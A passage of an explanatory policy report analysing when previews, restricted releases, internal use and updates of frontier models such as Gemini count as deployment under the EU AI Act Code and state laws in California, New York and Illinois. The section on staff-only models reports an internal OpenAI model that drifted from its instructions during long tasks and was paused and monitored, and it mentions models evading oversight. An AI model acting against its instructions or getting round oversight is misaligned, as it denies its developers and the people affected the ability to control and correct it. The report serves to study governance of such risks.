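Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but it can't postpone deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and it must not go ahead if they aren't.

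The Code also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing with most risks and methods, including time to design the tests, run them and analyze the results. A company that gives its evaluators a new model only a few days before launch would need a strong justification.

#### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators assess the model (Appendix 3.5). This is part of the full assessment, so it must also happen before the model is placed on the market. The evaluators need adequate access, information and time, and must not depend on the company financially or be under its control.

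The first of two exceptions applies if a company can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The second exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. It also must not pose any materially different danger. A small, cheap model might qualify, but a new flagship that outscores its predecessor usually won't.

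Gemini 2.5 Pro probably would not have qualified by comparison with Gemini 2.0, because it gave better answers on biology. The Code would have allowed Google to wait until after launch to give the model to the UK AISI only if another qualified evaluator had already tested it. One of Google's other outside testers may have done so.

#### The Model Report

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the model and its versions, give the results of all relevant evaluations, and justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. Google's six-page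 model card of April 2025 contained far less.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model is placed on the market. A company can provide it up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks. The extension gives the company time to finish the paperwork, but the risk assessment is still due before placement.

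Google's critics in 2025 wanted a public report, but the Code requires much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, and the Code sets no deadline for publishing it. Google could therefore meet every deadline for reporting to the AI Office and still publish no model card on launch day. Outsiders would then have to trust that the AI Office had received a proper report.

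The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish one document, a summary of the content used for training. Providers must also have a copyright policy and give technical information to businesses that build the model into their own products. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

### When an updated model needs a new assessment

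The Commission treats all versions from one pre-training run as one model, so releasing an upgraded preview isn't normally a new placement on the market. If Google made all three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro from the same run, they were one model under EU law, which Google placed on the market once.

But a model update can still require a new assessment. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. For example, further training may have made the model more capable, or the signatory may have given it new tools or more computing power for each answer. A serious incident or a better method of testing can also be grounds for updating the report.

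If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new report and a new full assessment before it makes the changed model available. If the update is needed for a reason outside its control, such as the discovery of a better test, it has a reasonable time to respond. The company then gives the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it.

If the Code had applied in May 2025, Google's duties for the second preview of 2.5 Pro would have depended on how much the model's abilities had changed. Google retested only one of the four areas of dangerous capability, cybersecurity, and the scores were similar. The Code lets a company rely on earlier results if they are still appropriate. The company needs some evidence that they are, but it makes the initial judgment itself.

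A wider release can also be a reason for a new report, even if the model stays the same. The Code lists material changes in how people use a model among the grounds for an update, and it names the number of users as a possible source of risk. Google may have changed the risks more by extending 2.5 Pro from subscribers to hundreds of millions of free users than by declaring the model stable in June. A company can avoid a second assessment by planning for the wider release in its first.

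Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month. A nine-month preview, like Gemini 3.1 Pro's, can therefore require another report before it ends.

### A worked example

Suppose that after August 2025 Google trains an entirely new frontier model and releases it on the same timetable as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It opens a free preview on day 0, a Tuesday, starts charging for API access on day 10 and declares general availability on day 84. There are no public holidays during this period.

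The table shows when each duty is due if Europeans get access at each of the three stages, assuming Google's evaluations take the suggested 20 business days.

| Duty | Europe included from the free preview | Europe included from the paid API | Europe included from general availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement on the market | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 84 |
| Latest start for evaluations | 28 days before the preview | 18 days before the preview | Day 56 |
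| Framework confirmed | 14 days before the preview | 4 days before the preview | Day 70 |
| Full assessment finished, including external evaluation | Before day 0 | Before day 10 | Before day 84 |
| Model Report due | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 84 |
| Model Report due with the longest extension | Day 21 | Day 31 | Day 105 |

If Europeans can use the free preview, Google must meet every deadline in the first column. Charging for the API on day 10 creates no new duty, because the model is already on the market. General availability on day 84 also creates no new duty if the model and its use stay the same. If Google introduces a materially more capable version on day 42, Google must complete a new full assessment and update its report before that day.

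The last column also shows what would happen if only general availability counted as placement. Europeans could use the model from day 0, but Google would not have to finish assessing it, or explain why its risks were acceptable, until twelve weeks later.

If Google instead leaves Europe out of the preview, it hasn't itself placed the model on the Union market until it opens the model there, and its deadlines come later. It doesn't have to make access from Europe technically impossible. Under the Blue Guide, a website isn't necessarily aimed at Europeans just because they can reach it, and authorities look at factors such as the languages and payment methods it offers. But a company that accepts European customers can't rely on a notice that the product is meant for Americans.

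Google's customers could still bring the model into Europe. If an American company builds the preview into an app and launches the app in France on day 20, the Commission considers the model placed on the Union market that day. Google would be the provider, unless it had excluded use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If it had, the American company would take on the provider's duties. A general ban on using previews in production probably wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't mention the Union.

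Parts of the Code also apply to releases that leave Europe out. Signatories promise to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, including at stages they may define by who has access. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and the Code's definition of "use" includes use by others. Google would therefore have some duties for a US-only preview, but it could finish the full assessment and the Model Report later. This leaves a safety gap, because someone in Texas could use the preview to attack a hospital in Germany.

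### Which rules applied when

None of these duties applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The European Commission promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Google opened its previews of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro during that year, so the duties applied but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. It can now demand information, test models itself, and require a provider to add safeguards or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

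The definition matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still in preview in mid-November 2026, more than three months after the Commission gained these powers. If previews didn't count, Google could have spent nine months offering Europeans what it called its most advanced model for complex tasks without ever placing it on the market.

#### How an early date can help a provider

Companies don't always benefit from a later placement date. For example, a provider might have opened a model as a preview in Europe on July 15, 2025 and made it generally available that September. If the preview counts as placement, the provider has until August 2027 to comply, but if only general availability counts, the duties applied from the September release. The provider would want the preview to count, which is the opposite of Google's interest in the dispute over 2.5 Pro.

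Whether previews count as placing on the market makes no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because both its experimental release and its general availability came before August 2025. Under either reading, Google would never have had to meet the new duties for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which it never made stable. If previews count, Google had until August 2027 to comply but planned to shut the model down in December 2025, and if they don't, the model was never on the market.

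The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as one model, so the transition period can cover more releases. If a provider placed a model on the market before August 2025 and later releases an improved version from the same pre-training run, the Commission treats both as the same model, and the 2027 deadline can cover the new version too. The Commission acknowledges that this may apply to a release "happening now", and that checking whether it does may require technical details that companies don't publish. A company could release a much stronger model in 2026 under the older model's deadline, and outsiders might not be able to tell.

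Ordinary product law is stricter because the Blue Guide gives each unit its own placement date. A washing machine sold after new rules take effect must comply even if the same type was on sale before. The Commission doesn't treat AI models this way. Google therefore couldn't easily use the Blue Guide's treatment of unfinished units to argue that a preview isn't yet on the market while also using the Commission's broader view of a model to claim the later deadline.

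An early placement date has another advantage under the Code. A model that was on the market before the Safety and Security chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without having gone through the full assessment, if the provider knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A provider that counts an early preview as placement may therefore gain a reference model, which it could use to exempt similar later models from external evaluation.

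#### Proposed changes and enforcement

In late 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems and simplify compliance. The amendments would also give more companies access to sandboxes and real-world testing. The Commission's summary of the proposal lists no change to what counts as placing a model on the market.

The Commission has had the power to fine providers for only four months, so there has been little time for a dispute over a preview to reach the Court of Justice. Such a dispute could begin with a customer, because businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if they believe its provider has broken the rules. If a European company built a product on a preview and Google refused to supply the required technical information because the model wasn't yet generally available, the AI Office would have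 to decide whether the model was already on the market.

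## How California, New York and other states define deploying

The Seoul signatories did not define "deploying", and EU law refers instead to placing a model on the market. California defined deploying in September 2025, and New York and Illinois then adopted nearly the same definition. In all three states, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to an outsider, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

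That exception gives Google its best legal argument that an experimental release isn't deployment. But the argument is weak for a release as open as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and even weaker for a paid preview.

### Which developers and models California covers

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and its duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review.

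The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A developer counts as large, and has further duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, a threshold Google exceeds many times over.

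It is harder to tell which Gemini models pass the computing threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models passed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to follow soon. SB 53 requires no report on a Gemini model below the threshold, whatever Google calls the release.

A model can also cross the threshold after its first preview, because the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Suppose a company opens a first preview of a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations. It then uses another 10^25 to train the model further, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and opens a second preview. The second preview is a frontier model and needs a report, even though the first did not.

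California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The review doesn't include the definition of "deploy".

### Making a model available to a third party

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Someone who types a question into AI Studio is using the model, and a programmer who connects an app to the Gemini API is combining the model with other software.

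The definition doesn't depend on payment, technical support, stability or permission to use the model in production. It also sets no minimum number of users, so one customer is enough. Unlike the EU's test, it doesn't require a commercial activity, so a developer can't argue that a free experiment falls outside the law because nobody pays for it.

Lawyers advising AI companies read it the same way. Mayer Brown (2025) replaced "deploying" with making a model available to a third party in a summary for clients. DLA Piper (2025) told clients that the report is due by the time they deploy and did not suggest that they could wait for a stable version.

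The required contents of the report are another reason not to delay publishing it. A developer must list the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. Google's ban on using experimental models in production, still in place in early 2025, is such a restriction. The legislature therefore expected developers to include these restrictions in the report, so having them is a poor reason for not publishing one.

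Another item on the list, the model's "release date", is more naturally read as the date of the release that the report accompanies, because the report is due at or before deployment. But SB 53 doesn't define the term, which could give Google some support. A company might argue that release comes after deployment and that the report belongs with the release.

### What the report must contain

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website no later than the moment it deploys a new frontier model. The same deadline applies when it deploys an older model that it has changed substantially. The report lists the model's release date, uses, restrictions, supported languages and kinds of output, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

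A large developer must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to follow its own safety framework

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

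A model card can serve as the report if it contains this information. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published. It must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

**The law requires companies to disclose external testing but doesn't require the testing itself.** A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but the legislature set no minimum. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

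Even so, the public would have learned more about Gemini 2.5 Pro if SB 53 had applied to it and the March release had counted as deployment. Google would have had to describe the extent of outside testing when it released the model on March 25, 2025. It would not have had to name the testers, which it did that August, or say when they got access. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part, and SB 53 imposes much the same duty with a deadline and a penalty.

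The legislature didn't prescribe particular internal tests either, but it required large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state can fine those that don't. In its current framework, Google promises a risk assessment before a model's first external deployment. If Google relies on that document to comply with SB 53, it would break California law by opening a public preview before finishing the assessment.

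Google could still weaken the promise by changing its framework. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval.

### Is a public preview an evaluation?

The exception covers access that a developer gives outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It plainly fits contracted testers such as Apollo Research, and government institutes, when Google gives them an unreleased model to examine. It also fits contractors who rate a model's answers so that the developer can train it further.

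For a public experimental release to qualify for the exception, Google would have to show that gathering feedback is a way of developing or evaluating a model. A court would also have to consider Google's purpose rather than its users', and accept that development or evaluation was the primary purpose.

#### Feedback as development

"Developing" suits Google better than "evaluating". An evaluation usually has chosen questions and a way of scoring the answers, and someone who wants help with a cover letter supplies neither. But Google may use many free users' prompts to improve its products, which is development in an ordinary sense.

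If gathering feedback were enough to exempt a release, hardly any release would count as deployment, even general availability. The California Legislature instructed that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and in its findings it called for timely and accurate information from developers. A court would have to ignore both to accept a reading that exempts almost every release.

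#### Whose purpose counts

Grammatically, either the giver or the recipient could be the one evaluating. If you leave a car at a garage for the purpose of inspecting it, the garage does the inspecting. But when a drug company gives volunteers a new drug for the purpose of evaluating it, the volunteers mostly take it to get well, and the company does the evaluating.

If the users' purpose is what matters, Google loses, since most people opened 2.5 Pro to get something done. The developer's purpose is probably the better reading, because the phrase describes why the developer makes the model available. That reading helps Google less than it might seem, because a court can infer a company's purpose from its conduct and doesn't have to accept the label on the product.

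Google opened 2.5 Pro to everyone, whereas a drug company running a trial selects its volunteers, decides beforehand what to measure and stops when it has enough data.

#### Money, benchmarks and the consumer app

A paid release can still be a test, since a company might charge testers to cover its costs. But paying customers are normally buying the use of a model, so evaluation seems unlikely to have been Google's main reason for selling developers the preview of 2.5 Pro.

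Advertising benchmark scores is weaker evidence, because a company may publish scores to attract good testers. Still, the scores show that the company has already done a good deal of evaluation, and comparing its model with rivals' models encourages people to switch.

Putting the model in a consumer app is stronger evidence of deployment, because Google said it rolled the model out for free to reach more people, which is a reason to distribute a product.

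The case for the exception was therefore strongest on the first day, for the free version in AI Studio, but even then it was not strong. It became much weaker when Google released the model to free app users and began billing. There is almost no case for applying the exception to Google's 2026 previews, because Google now lets developers use API previews in production. A business that sells a service built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview plainly has the model "for use" under the definition.

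The exception also applies to each grant of access separately. If Google gave a model to a safety institute and opened it to subscribers on the same morning, only the subscriber release would count as deployment. A long private evaluation beforehand doesn't delay the report once customers have access.

Some public access might qualify as evaluation. For example, a company could put an unnamed model on a website where visitors see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Because the site exists to compare models, the company could fairly claim that its primary purpose is evaluation. Yet a visitor could also use the model to plan a crime. Because the legislature based its definition on purpose, the definition can exclude some access that is just as easy to misuse as the access it covers.

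### New York's RAISE Act

An early New York State Senate draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had stricter wording, exempting access only "as reasonably necessary" for purposes such as developing or evaluating a model. Under that test, Google's sincerity would have mattered less, and the company would have had to explain why it needed the whole public to evaluate 2.5 Pro when a smaller group might have been enough.

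The legislature had dropped the necessity test by the time it passed the bill in June 2025, but the definition was still broader than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined deploying a model as using it or making it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties". Under that definition, Google would have deployed a new Gemini model if it used the model to write its own advertisements, even if no outsider had seen it. The bill made exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models, and for complying with the law.

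Before deploying a model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included 100 deaths or serious injuries. Whether a preview counted as deployment would therefore have affected whether Google could release it, as well as when its safety protocol was due.

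The governor signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article and removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the definition of "deploy", the exception and the contents of the transparency report match California's word for word. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lawmakers also dropped a size test based on spending on computing power.

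New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the State Senate's official page of the state code (2026). Google therefore has no duty under it yet.

Internal use no longer counts as deployment in New York. Instead, as in California, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every three months. In California a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while in New York the state has to agree to the new schedule.

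Under a New York requirement that California lacks, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of oversight. The statement covers the developer's ownership, offices and contacts. Because developing a model is enough to require the filing, a company can't avoid it by calling a release experimental. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

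The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that a company that only uses someone else's model through an API isn't a frontier developer. If a New York bank builds a chatbot on a Gemini preview, only Google has to produce the report.

New York may eventually specify whether previews count as deployment. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can adopt rules to implement it, including further publication requirements. The office could, for instance, explain by rule when a public beta is primarily for evaluation.

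### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Other states have AI laws, but there is no sign of a fourth law of this kind by December 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds "researching" to the exception, which covers access for "researching, developing, or evaluating" a model. The addition most obviously helps academics who want to study a model before launch. Google could argue that it researches a model by watching how the public uses it, but it would still have to show that research was the primary purpose of giving the public access.

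Law firms have described the Illinois act's start dates differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists transparency reports among the duties that start on January 1, 2028. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start on January 1, 2027, and the rules on frameworks and audits start later. The text of the act favors Wilson Sonsini's reading, because the 2028 date appears in the clauses on frameworks and audits but not in the clause on transparency reports.

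From 2027, Illinois requires large developers to summarize the risk assessments they conducted under their frameworks, but it won't require them to have a framework until 2028. This gap makes little difference for Google, since California already requires a framework.

From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act, including its deadline for transparency reports, but doesn't test models. If Google opened a preview in March and published its report in June, the auditor would have to decide whether Google deployed the model in March. That decision could be the first independent ruling on a preview. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

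New York's final act has no such audit, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. A New York State Assembly bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would add outside verification of whether developers follow their frameworks.

The table compares the triggers, with New York's original version included to show what lawmakers gave up.

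| Law | What counts as deploying | Main exception | What is due at or before deployment | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Making a model available to a third party | Access mainly for developing or evaluating it | Transparency report | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Using a model, or making it foreseeably available to others | Training, developing, evaluating, or complying with the law | Published safety protocol and safeguards | Replaced in March 2026 | $10 million, then $30 million |
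| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Transparency report | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Also covers researching the model | Transparency report, with summaries in machine-readable form | January 1, 2027 for reports; 2028 for frameworks and audits | $1 million, then $3 million |

An early deployment date can also spare a company some work, as it can in Europe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in preview in mid-November 2026. If Google makes the same version stable in early 2027 and the preview counts as deployment, Google deployed the model before New York's law took effect and owes no report there. If only general availability counts, Google would owe the report in 2027. A company that had argued for years that previews aren't deployment would find it awkward to argue the opposite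 to avoid a report.

### When a model is "substantially modified"

All three laws call for another report when a company deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but none defines the phrase. Instead, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require another report.

A change from preview to general availability doesn't meet the test if the model stays the same. Google reported no changes between the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview of June 5, 2025 and the stable release twelve days later. Under SB 53, the report would have been due with the preview, and the stable release would not have required another. Google moved Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of preview in May 2026 without updating the model card, which is consistent with this reading.

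Moving from one preview to the next is harder to classify because the weights change. In May 2025, Google updated its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* model card three days after the second preview replaced the first. Had SB 53 applied, the update would have been three days late if the change was substantial, and Google would not have had to publish anything new if it wasn't. Google only partially retested the new version, which suggests the change wasn't substantial but doesn't settle the question.

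To decide whether a modification is substantial, a developer could compare benchmark scores, measure the computing power used for further training, or check whether the model has gained a new ability, such as operating a computer. Google's September 2025 framework provided for new tests after material gains in ability, which would be a sensible criterion here too. Whichever measure a company chooses, it should compare the new version with the last one it reported on. If it compares each version only with the one before, it can improve a model a great deal through small changes that never count as substantial.

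Google could extend a preview from subscribers to everyone, or start charging for it, without modifying the model. SB 53 would not require a new report in that case, but the EU's Code of Practice can require a signatory to update its report when the way people use a model changes materially.

The state has some power over a company that sets its criterion too high, because the company must publish the criterion, which opens it to criticism, and can be fined for ignoring it. But a vague criterion is hard to violate. New York's version may help a little, because from January developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the question, while California requires them only to describe their approach.

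### Google's reports since the law took effect

SB 53 requires a developer to publish transparency reports on its own website, not to file them with the state, so the place to look for Google's is its model cards. On Google DeepMind's list, the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are dated the day each preview opened, in February and March 2026. So Google met the deadline for both if the cards contain the required summaries.

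This doesn't prove that Google considers a preview to be deployment. It had already published a model card on the day it opened Gemini 3 Pro, six weeks before the duties began, and may have decided after the 2.5 Pro dispute that publishing on launch day was less trouble. Either way, Google no longer needs the exception for models it documents on time, and a California court may never have to decide whether a public preview counts as deployment.

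If it did, only the attorney general could bring the case. The maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for Google, though a public finding that it had broken a safety law would hurt more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

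That criticism is fair for a report's contents, since an outsider can't tell whether a summary of unpublished tests is accurate. It applies less to timing, because anyone can see when a preview opened and whether it had a model card at the time. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

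From January 1, 2027, California must publish annual, anonymized reports on safety incidents and on what whistleblowers have told the attorney general. SB 53 does not require an official list of missing or late transparency reports.

### Federal preemption

Congress could replace these laws with a national one. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but AI Governance Handbook's *US State Laws* (2026) noted in May that the state laws continue to apply unless a federal statute overrides them. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) still described the three states as having essentially created a national framework without federal action.

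The states have also prepared for federal rules in different ways. California and New York may let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead of their rules on reporting safety incidents, but the developer must still publish the transparency report required by state law. Illinois lets a developer satisfy the whole act by following a designated federal standard, if that standard includes equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. If such a standard required public reports only at general availability, Google could open a preview in Illinois without publishing a report, but would still owe one in California and New York on the first day of the preview.

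## Limited access, internal use and updated models

Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so it clearly counts as deployed under the public-access test. The test is harder to apply when a company gives access only to selected customers, hides a model's name, keeps a model for its own staff, or changes a model that people already use. In these cases, the duties to test a model, let outsiders test it and publish the results may also need to start at different times.

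### Selected customers

On October 28, 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cybersecurity defenders, almost two weeks before opening it to paying customers. Carbon was already one of the strongest models in the world, scoring 59 on an Artificial Analysis index, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Constantin reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026).

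If deployment means open public access, Google deployed Carbon on November 10. Under California's definition, Google deployed it on October 28, because the defenders were third parties who got the model mainly to find and fix software flaws, not to evaluate the model. If Carbon passed the state's computing threshold, its transparency report was due that day. In the EU, a single customer could have been enough to place the model on the market.

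The November release had limits too. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that consumers needed a plan that starts at $100 a month in the US. But developers could buy access through the API from $2 per million tokens of input. Charging for access doesn't vet the people who buy it, so for the purpose of preventing misuse, the release was public.

Google controlled the defenders' access much more tightly. On its page for the *Fairwind Program*, Google DeepMind says it runs background checks on organizations that apply. Partners may give the specialized cybersecurity model only to their own security teams, must track which employees use it, and may not share or resell access. These rules stop a criminal from simply signing up, but they offer less protection against an employee misusing the model or the model making a mistake on a live system. The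 program is meant for governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, so a mistake could affect patients or phone customers who never chose to use Gemini.

Limited access can also reach many people. If a program had 650 partners and each gave access to 20 employees, 13,000 people could use a model that the company had not released to the public.

Google should therefore finish its own tests for dangerous capabilities before a release like this. The exception for low-risk releases in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) might cover Carbon's first release, but a model that defenders want because it is good at finding vulnerabilities is a poor candidate for skipping the tests. There is no sign that Google skipped them, and it published cybersecurity scores with the announcement.

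Outside testing could continue during the restricted preview if the developer's own results leave a wide safety margin. The developer can publish a short card when the preview begins and save the longer report for the public release. Anthropic combined restricted access with publication in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations for defensive security work and published a system card at the same time.

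### An unnamed model on a comparison site

In May 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, began seeing answers from a model called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". When OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, it confirmed that this had been a version of the new model. Google did something similar in August 2025 with an image generator that appeared on the site as "nano-banana".

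Anyone could use these models, so they pass the public-access test. But visitors comparing anonymous answers couldn't choose which model they got. This made it hard to plan a long cyberattack with one model, because the next question might go to a different one. A model could still give one dangerous answer, such as a correction to someone's method for making a toxin.

California's exception for evaluation may cover a public website that hosts unnamed models, because the site's main purpose is to compare them. Google's current framework is stricter. Its exception for low-risk releases doesn't fit, because a website open to everyone isn't a private release to a particular group, so Google would have to assess a new frontier model before putting it on the site. Google's rule is better because a developer can run its own tests without revealing the model's name.

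A better reason to delay publication is that a detailed card would probably reveal who made the model, and voters might then favor a company they like. The developer could wait to publish the card until people can choose the model by name, provided that the trial is short. Without that limit, a developer could leave a powerful model on a comparison site for months and never document it. The anonymous trial doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4o's system card until August 2024, almost three months after the launch.

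### Models that only staff can use

An internal model can be dangerous even if no customer sees it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and gave to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access.

OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It also changed the model's training because it had found that the model retained instructions less reliably during long tasks. When OpenAI restored staff access, it added a monitor that could pause a session and let the user decide whether the model should continue.

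The hardest case is a model that a whole company uses but never releases. The episode shows why that case matters, although it isn't an exact example because OpenAI had limited access even among its staff. A model that works for hours inside a company may be able to read the company's code, run its programs and change its security settings. If the model acts against its instructions, or someone steals it, people outside the company may suffer even though they never had access to it.

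The definitions based on outside access don't cover internal use, though the EU guidelines and California's law have separate provisions for it. The companies' own rules are narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has deployed externally, and some internal ones "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". Google requires approval before "high-risk" internal use if a model has reached certain levels of ability in AI research or evading oversight. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own employees.

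Both companies therefore worry more about what an internal model might do on its own than about what an employee might do with it. That makes sense for a small, vetted team, but less sense for tens of thousands of employees.

In its framework, Google promises a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a model's first external deployment, but not before its first internal one. Google also runs lighter checks after it finishes rounds of training, and these may show that a model needs the full assessment. If it does neither, Google might not know that a model has reached the level at which high-risk internal use needs approval.

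Before staff start using a new model for important work, the developer should test whether it follows instructions over long tasks and whether it tries to get around restrictions. Outside testers could examine it confidentially. A public model card would have little value for a model that only the developer's staff can use. The developer could still report serious failures, as OpenAI did in July, and give the test results to a government.

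### A stronger version under the same name

When a company automatically switches developers to a new version, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, any new faults can affect the developers' customers. Anyone who wants to misuse the model can also use any new abilities.

No definition of first release handles this well, because the model is already out. The question is how much a model must change before the developer has to test it again. Google answers this in two steps in its 2026 framework:

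1. After a round of further training, Google compares the new version with the last one that went through a full assessment. It looks at features such as the model's size and origin, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks.
2. If the new version is materially more capable, Google asks whether the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. It may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to find out.

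Google has to repeat the full assessment only if both answers are yes.

The comparison in the first step keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a company treats a 10-point improvement on a test as material and releases five updates that each add 4 points. If each update were compared only with the previous version, none would require a new assessment, although the model would end up scoring 20 points higher. Under Google's rule, the third update triggers an assessment because the total improvement has reached 12 points.

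The test has two weaknesses. Google itself judges whether an improvement could undermine its case for safety, and the test covers only gains in ability, though an update can also make a model more dangerous by weakening its refusals. If a new version is no better at biology but easier to trick into answering forbidden questions, its safeguards need new tests, even if the old capability results still hold.

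When a company updates a model, publishing a short addition to the existing model card is usually enough. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, says that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the earlier card for hardware and software details. The company should publish the addition before it switches users to the new version, because developers may want to stay on the old one while it is still available.

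### A new product or mode

In early February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, for subscribers who paid $200 a month. It published the system card about three weeks later.

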